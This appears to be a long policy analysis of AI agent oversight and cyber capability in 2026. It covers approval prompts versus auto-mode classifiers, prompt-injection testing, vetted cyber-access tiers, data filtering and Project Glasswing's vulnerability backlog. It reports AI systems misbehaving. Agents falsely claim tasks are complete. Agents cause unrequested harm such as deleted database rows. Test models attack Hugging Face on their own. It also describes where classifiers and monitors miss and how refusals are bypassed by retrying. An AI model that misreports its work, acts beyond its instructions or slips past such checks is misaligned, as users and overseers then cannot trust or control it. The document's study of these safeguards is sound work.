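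Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. By its grading, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database.

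This comparison is closer to real harm than the planted commands are, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions trigger flags. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Users also choose their mode, and those who work on important systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, which would make manual sessions look worse. Auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse. Only a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode could settle which mode is safer.

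### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Several differences probably contribute. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do about a task the user already understands, while a command is in code and its effect may depend on files the user has never opened. A plan also arrives before any work begins, so it is easy to change, whereas refusing a command interrupts a job already under way. Users might also see one plan for every fifty commands.

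But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore shows that people pay attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

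Agents should probably ask users fewer, larger questions, and the timing of those questions also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised an agent through tasks with many steps. Checking at points along the way cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It probably saved time because a mistake caught halfway leaves less work to redo. The experiment did not measure harm, but early checks also matter when harm cannot be undone.

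People may think about a larger question and still defer to the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experts in causal inference data to analyse with a coding agent. The experts had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to continue a policy. Each decision had two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for whichever one a coin flip had selected. The experts didn't know about the coin flip.

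The experts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's random preferences alone were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations. Afterwards, more than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

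Neither option was wrong, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experts might have resisted a bad suggestion. Still, the result weakens the case for replacing fifty small prompts with one large one. People who would reject a plan that misread their request may accept a dangerous plan that sounds reasonable. A plan also leaves out most of what happens later. For example, a user who approves "remove the unused files" hasn't seen which files the agent will decide are unused.

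### Independent studies of approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct independent comparison. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's instructions required. The other seven went beyond the instructions, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

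One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the user to decide. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent, in seconds |
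|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| A model decides when to ask | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

The model in the second group asked about all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. A classifier that blocked every action the model asked about would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the user wanted. Much of the difference between auto mode and an approval prompt may therefore come from what happens after the system detects a risk, not from how well it detects risks.

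Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people refuse more often either. Like the early refusal rate in Anthropic's study, this suggests that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Perhaps people who have written their own rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. But Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

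Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, although the unrequested actions were milder. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and participants saw at most 18 prompts. They also distinguished between risks when asked about every action, with 88% approving an unrequested phone call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post about the trip. Some approvals were probably sensible, since a user may welcome an offer they didn't ask for. The comparison suggests that clear prompts can make approval much more useful for everyday tasks, though participants still approved two in five unrequested actions.

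Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always give approval prompts the same care. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for careless approvals, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

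Awareness of the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The answers were self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

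Other companies also try to reduce the number of prompts. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or give broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. It also recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. That would help people focus on the few prompts where a mistake is permanent.

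### How often classifiers miss

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Who ran it | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases, March 2026 | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, March 2026 | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Commands planted in 1,053 sessions, August 2026 | A research company for Anthropic | 11% |
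| Invented attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research with Anthropic | 7% |

The highest rate, 81%, comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation. They wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not, and they attribute the gap between their rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer such ambiguous tasks, but ambiguity also led to most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so the rate on the same tasks may now be lower.

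Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented examples and shared some of them so Anthropic could improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in outside material could make an agent do something harmful. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which has a similar feature called Auto-review.

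With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so the test could measure little of what auto mode adds. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Codex's Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by about 69%. The clearer evidence that automatic review works against hidden instructions therefore comes from a product made by Anthropic's competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 69% figure may be out of date.

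In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

Even a classifier with a low miss rate will probably let a dangerous action through if an agent attempts enough of them. If an agent attempts ten in a year and the classifier misses each independently with a probability of 11%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Anthropic acknowledges that any defence based on probabilities will miss something, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, which limits what agents are able to do. Containment can fail too, and the company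 says many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

A sandbox limits the damage when a classifier misses something, and the classifier can stop harm inside the sandbox's boundary. Users can also block certain actions outright. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the robotics company Nuro do this for the most dangerous commands, and that one of them goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

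Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it found that people catch about one dangerous command in seven. The testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, which is a different task from that of an engineer who checks three important changes a week. No study covered here has measured how well people review occasional, important changes.

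Auto mode became the default on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans in August. By December, Anthropic had made it the built-in default for interactive sessions in the newest version on every plan. Claude Code still normally prompts the user before certain actions, such as deleting critical folders.

### An agent's account of its own work

Users who don't watch each action depend on the agent's report of what it did. That report is also a form of disclosure, and it is useful only if it is honest and complete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A user who is told that a task is complete has little reason to check for these problems.

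Approval prompts and plans can both mislead users when they rely on the agent's own description of what it intends to do. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem by judging the proposed action and ignoring the agent's explanation. The equivalent for users would be a record of actions that the surrounding software keeps, so the agent can't leave anything out. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

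## Does restricting cyber capabilities to vetted users keep them from attackers?

A warning works only if the reader wants to avoid harm, and an attacker doesn't. Usage policies and signed promises have the same weakness, since someone willing to break into a network would presumably lie about their intentions to get access.

Developers try to withhold the most dangerous abilities from people they haven't vetted. This seems to keep the strongest hacking models away from most of the public. Whether it prevents attacks is much less clear, because attackers can use open-weight models instead, and developers can't see what they do with them.

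### The restrictions in use

Developers most commonly restrict a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, and they often add a classifier to block any the model might accept. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses from high-risk ones. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have little or no defensive purpose, and users can't get those blocks lifted through the ordinary application process. High-risk uses are harder to handle because security teams need many of them. For example, a team may test a server by trying to break into it as a criminal would.

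Rate limits and bans apply to users instead of individual requests. A rate limit works best when an attack takes many attempts, as password guessing does. It helps less when the attacker needs only one working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A company bans a user only after noticing misuse, and the ban achieves little if the same person can open another account.

Identity checks make bans harder to escape and may deter people who don't want a company to know who they are. But they can't establish what someone intends. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission; identity checks can establish only the first of these.

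Developers can also leave hacking material out of a model's training data. Unlike the other restrictions, this can still have an effect after people download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

### OpenAI's tiers

*Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025) proposed "differential access", which would give cyber defenders better access to AI than other people get. It called for clear criteria for sorting users into tiers, and companies have since written their own.

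In May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The preview model was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much better at hacking. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of vetted access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table summarises the current rules, as OpenAI describes them.

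| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Ordinary users | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, after stronger checks |
| Intended work | Code review, patching, threat modelling | Also malware analysis and incident response | Also authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| What it unlocks | Nothing extra | Fewer refusals on several general models | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
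| What it doesn't unlock | Specialised cyber models | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval |

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over a vetted user's account. Even after approval, the extra permissions stay off until someone turns them on. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and customers may not resell their access.

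In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block vetted defenders from malicious activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Users in every Daybreak tier may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Monitoring might reveal a breach of that rule, but OpenAI can't always tell from a request who owns the target.

Compliance can be much higher with Red access than with Blue. In an OpenAI test described in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. Its predecessor had complied with 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about persistent refusals.

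The test probably concentrated on riskier tasks, such as developing exploits, although TechRadar describes the requests as ones that defenders usually make. OpenAI recommends Blue to most security teams, which would make little sense if it refused 98% of their everyday work. If the test did concentrate on riskier tasks, an attacker who got through Blue's checks would get very little help with them, and most of the protection depends on the checks for Red.

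Defenders without Red access can still benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved firms, including IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, use the models on behalf of customers who get no direct access themselves. Many organisations can benefit this way, while OpenAI has relatively few users to vet and watch.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

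In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would limit access to the cyber abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Astra can find previously unknown flaws, even in many well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. During testing, it found two such flaws and used them together. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, which is coordinated vulnerability disclosure as defined earlier.

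*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got Astra's full cyber abilities at first. The public version was to have stronger safeguards. In one cyber test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share carried out fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. How much this reduces risk depends on which requests Astra still carried out, since one useful exploit could matter more than many harmless answers.

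The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review a flagged action, but a task run through the company's API stops. A review can help when an agent oversteps its instructions, though it relies on the user's good faith.

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. It outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, and OpenAI initially offered it only to selected Red customers but planned to extend it to the rest. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. That was more than five times as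 many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results support both access and restriction. Developers had inspected and hardened Firefox and Linux for years, but the model still found flaws that they could now repair. However, someone with an ordinary Linux account could use one of those exploits to take full control of the machine.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic also had a single level of vetted access until October 2026, when it introduced three. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

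| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
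| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. Individuals must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing company applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together.

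These requirements cover the applicant's work and permission as well as their identity. They still depend partly on what applicants say about themselves, so Anthropic keeps data from most users in the programme to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

Anthropic loosens the safeguards on its strongest models, the Mythos series, even for individuals with Defense Access, though only for defensive work. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on Astra for Blue users and trains separate cyber models for Red users. A separate model is simpler to protect, since a user either has access to it or doesn't. Anthropic's approach lets more defenders use its best models, but relies on the safeguards to classify work correctly by tier. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may still block permitted work.

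Google has a similar scheme. Shao reports that its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Taking hacking material out of training

None of these access checks work on an open-weight model, because its developer can't control who runs it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead tried to reduce the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. It removed security-related material from the training data and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, but kept general programming material. Its aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid using open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

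Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and gave both versions the same test. In each task, a model gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently published flaw (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The results below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
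|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth. Without it, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

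Allowing three attempts hides some of the loss. If every task were equally hard and each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of solving a task would be:

1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% would then correspond to a success rate of about 54% per attempt, and a score of 81% to about 43%. By that measure, the model lost about a fifth of its ability. But an attacker may also be able to try again.

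Filtering has worked much better in other subjects. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical material from the data used to train models of different sizes. The effect grew with size, and the largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out certain biology texts left models with little knowledge relevant to biological threats, without reducing their general ability. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore that knowledge.

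The difference may arise because hacking depends less on specialised facts and more on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Moonshot may also have removed the material too late. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro was trained further from the same base as K3, and the removal applied only to the later stages of training, whereas the medical and biology studies filtered the data for the first stage, pretraining. Moonshot's result therefore shows that late removal takes away little hacking ability from a model that keeps its programming skills, but it doesn't show how much filtering from the start would take away.

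The removal probably made even less difference to attackers than to the model, because attackers could already use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. If the scores are comparable, the removal meant that the better of the two open models scored 85.7% instead of 90.5%. Moonshot also measured the model as released, but someone who downloads it can train it further.

Governments may try to limit what companies release. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws. AsiaOne describes the proposal as a draft open for public comment.

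### Misuse detected and harm prevented

A company can count the accounts it bans for misuse, but not every ban prevents an attack. Suppose it bans 100 attackers, of whom 30 already have what they need, 50 switch to another model, and 20 give up. The bans have prevented 20 attacks. If the 50 who switch do worse with the other model, the bans also prevent some additional harm, but the company can't observe it.

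The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, allows a somewhat better estimate of what safeguards prevent. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face by themselves. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. It later tested those safeguards again and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

This is more informative than a count of bans because it concerns a known attack. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and the attacker was an AI agent that couldn't respond to a block by buying access elsewhere. Identity checks on customers would not have stopped the attack, since the models were running inside OpenAI. OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later, so even a well-vetted user can miss what a model is doing.

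Companies' threat reports suggest that AI is changing cyberattacks gradually. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes from the work of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, especially researching targets and deceiving people. He reads an assessment by the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, the same way. TechRadar reports that criminals have also used AI agents to automate entire attacks. These findings are compatible because automation can make a familiar attack cheaper without changing how it works.

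However, AI companies mainly see misuse of their own services. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately may not appear in their reports, even if the attack succeeds. A fall in detected misuse could mean that the restrictions have deterred attackers, or that attackers have moved somewhere with less monitoring.

In one clear example, the user who switched models after a refusal was a victim rather than an attacker. Anthropic's models refused when Hugging Face tried to use them to respond to the breach, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Forlini reports that Hugging Face said it had no choice.

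Vetting could have helped only if the company had arranged it before the attack. Even Anthropic's current two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a company already under attack. Restrictions are therefore likely to hinder prepared security teams much less than small organisations that first think about access during an emergency.

### Saxe's case for wide access

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks restrictions like these make people less safe. Attackers can use AI to find flaws, but defenders can use the same AI to fix them, often before releasing the software. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and control the systems under attack. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

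Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models where dedicated staff can monitor and block them. They can use open-weight models, which are only months behind, and retrain them to be more useful for attacks. Restricting closed models would mainly keep them from defenders. Saxe wants companies to make their strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring users and responding quickly to abuse.

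His proposal still includes friction, since a company that detects abuse would block the user. The disagreement is mostly about whether checks should come before or after access. Monitoring burdens fewer honest users, but someone misusing the model for the first time may get help with an attack before anyone notices. Vetting can prevent that first misuse, but it delays or excludes many people who would never have caused harm.

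The Hugging Face case supports Saxe, as does OpenAI's admission that limits on Astra will stop some legitimate defensive work. Demand for Red Team Access has also made Anthropic's reviews slower than planned, so qualified testers are waiting. Supporters of restrictions accept that they have drawbacks like these, and the examples don't show that the drawbacks outweigh the harm prevented.

Saxe's claim about numbers is weaker, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw to get into a network, while defenders have to deal with all of them. He also lists problems that let attackers into most networks, such as outdated software with known flaws and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Defenders have known how to fix these for years. A better model may not help those who still haven't, unless they also have the staff and motivation to use it. Saxe expects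 defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are losing, but the backlog suggests that many organisations are slow to act even when they know what to do.

His claim that attackers avoid monitored models is plausible, but if they settle for weaker models because they fear bans, then monitoring, a form of friction, has already reduced their options. The benefit depends on how much weaker the alternatives are. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. This was better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for cyber tasks, but well behind the leading American models.

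Safeguards on closed models may have contributed to the gap. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the results fit a US official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. If that happened, Fable's refusals could have kept hacking skills out of those outputs. Blocking requests would then also limit what open models could learn from closed ones, a benefit that Saxe's argument leaves out. But any such protection was short-lived. On Moonshot's own test, the Kimi models' score rose from 33% to 81% in a single update, even after the removal of security material.

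Saxe's observation that no crisis has occurred is also hard to interpret. He published his article on 1 July 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and the release of Astra. Companies were already restricting their models by then, so the absence of a crisis could mean either that AI attacks were less dangerous than people feared or that the restrictions were working. A more serious problem is that his claim that attackers avoid monitored models is in tension with the threat reports. If he is right, reports from the companies that run those models are poor evidence of how much attackers use AI.

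The strength of Saxe's case depends on the kind of attacker. A well-funded team can run an open model, retrain it and add its own expertise, so losing access to Astra may not hinder the team much. An unskilled attacker has more to gain from a model that can complete an attack without guidance, and is less able to make a weaker model do the same. Vetting therefore probably protects better against unskilled attackers than against the skilled teams he has in mind.

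Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he fears that China could indirectly control the models that run on other countries' servers. He accepts that stronger open models would give attackers more capability, but considers dependence on Chinese models a greater danger. Evidence about attackers' use of AI can only partly settle whether he is right, because his view is also a judgement about national security. With an open release, companies would also lose the monitoring that makes his proposal for closed models easier to defend.

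## Does a staged release give defenders enough time?

An attacker who can't get a restricted hacking model can wait for an equally good open-weight model. A staged release lets defenders use the restricted model during that wait to find and fix flaws. In 2026, the wait seems to have lasted about five months. Companies with their own security teams fixed many flaws quickly. But by November, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

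OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February and the full model in November. That delay gave researchers time to study misuse. With a model that finds software flaws, defenders have a more specific job to finish:

time to find + check + report + patch + install < time until others have a similar model

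Installing a patch matters as much as the other steps, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was and may leave anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger than before. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready protects users less than it used to.

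### Project Glasswing

The largest test of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual.

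Anthropic widened access in stages. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. At that point, the company still wanted to make models of this class generally available, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards against misuse. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), it let business customers have their code scanned by a newer model, Mythos 5, and receive the results, but not use the model directly. The vetted access tiers described earlier followed in October.

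One middle stage is to scan customers' code without giving them direct access to the model. A customer learns what to fix in its own code, but an attacker who takes over the customer's account can't ask the model to write an exploit for someone else's code. The customer still has to write and install the fixes.

### From a finding to a patch

What partners fix in their own products is mostly invisible to outsiders. The open-source part of the project is easier to follow, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws reach each stage. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical:

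- Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them, or 28%.
- Of those, 1,587 were real, and 1,094 were both real and of high or critical severity.
- Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of those.

The 530 include an estimated 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. If the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, about 62% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, really are high or critical. The 75 patches would then cover about 2% of them.

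Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually gives maintainers 90 days before the details become public, and most of that time had yet to pass. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches in its count. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

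To help test these explanations, the table compares the May count by Anthropic (2026) with a later count that Anthropic published in November. Both counts include flaws of every severity, so the numbers are larger than those above.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
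| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between the two counts, from 6% to 12%, so some patches had just needed more time. But the second count came 164 days after the first, when the 90-day window had long passed for everything reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by then, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 reports. The early date of the first count therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

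The backlog also grew at every stage. Outside firms checked about 27 findings a day between May and November, while Anthropic's models added about 91. At that rate, the firms would need nearly three years to check the findings that nobody had checked or sent straight to maintainers. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day, and more than 4,400 reports had no known patch. Many of those reports will never need one, because they are mistaken or duplicate someone else's earlier report.

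The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 of them new since September. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied. Neither company is a neutral judge, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models. The larger number seems the better guide to whether code has been repaired, but it may still miss unannounced fixes.

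Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of the checked findings were real. That figure excludes the five in six findings that outside firms haven't checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Severity is uncertain too. Cornelißen relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Defenders therefore probably have fewer flaws to fix urgently than the headline numbers suggest.

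### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that defenders have 4 to 7 months before open models catch up with closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with the closed model that had the most similar results, and compared the two models' release dates.

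In one set of tests, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. NIST ran its own tests and also judged the two models to have similar cyber abilities.

The other tests were simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI has few such simulations, so it considers this weaker evidence. The simulations also have no defenders who respond to the attack, so they show what a model can do against a passive network.

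Open models were also cheaper. One attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the last got less far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict when open models would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. Soon after, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced the next open model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

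Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3, at first giving access only to selected security partners. It published the weights in early autumn, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that the model had reached Mythos's level. If he is right, the head start lasted about five months from April, which is within AISI's range. Anthropic had predicted in June that other companies would need another 6 to 12 months.

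### Comparing the lag with the work

Five months is tight, by a rough estimate. As of May, maintainers had taken two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but that average leaves out the slow cases because it covers only flaws they had already patched. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days between a fix in Firefox's code and the release that delivered it to users, and describes Firefox as close to the best case. Businesses typically need weeks or months. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, from the outlet that published Poireault (2026), reports a finding by Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

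If the three months describe how long organisations take to install a fix, the steps add up as follows:

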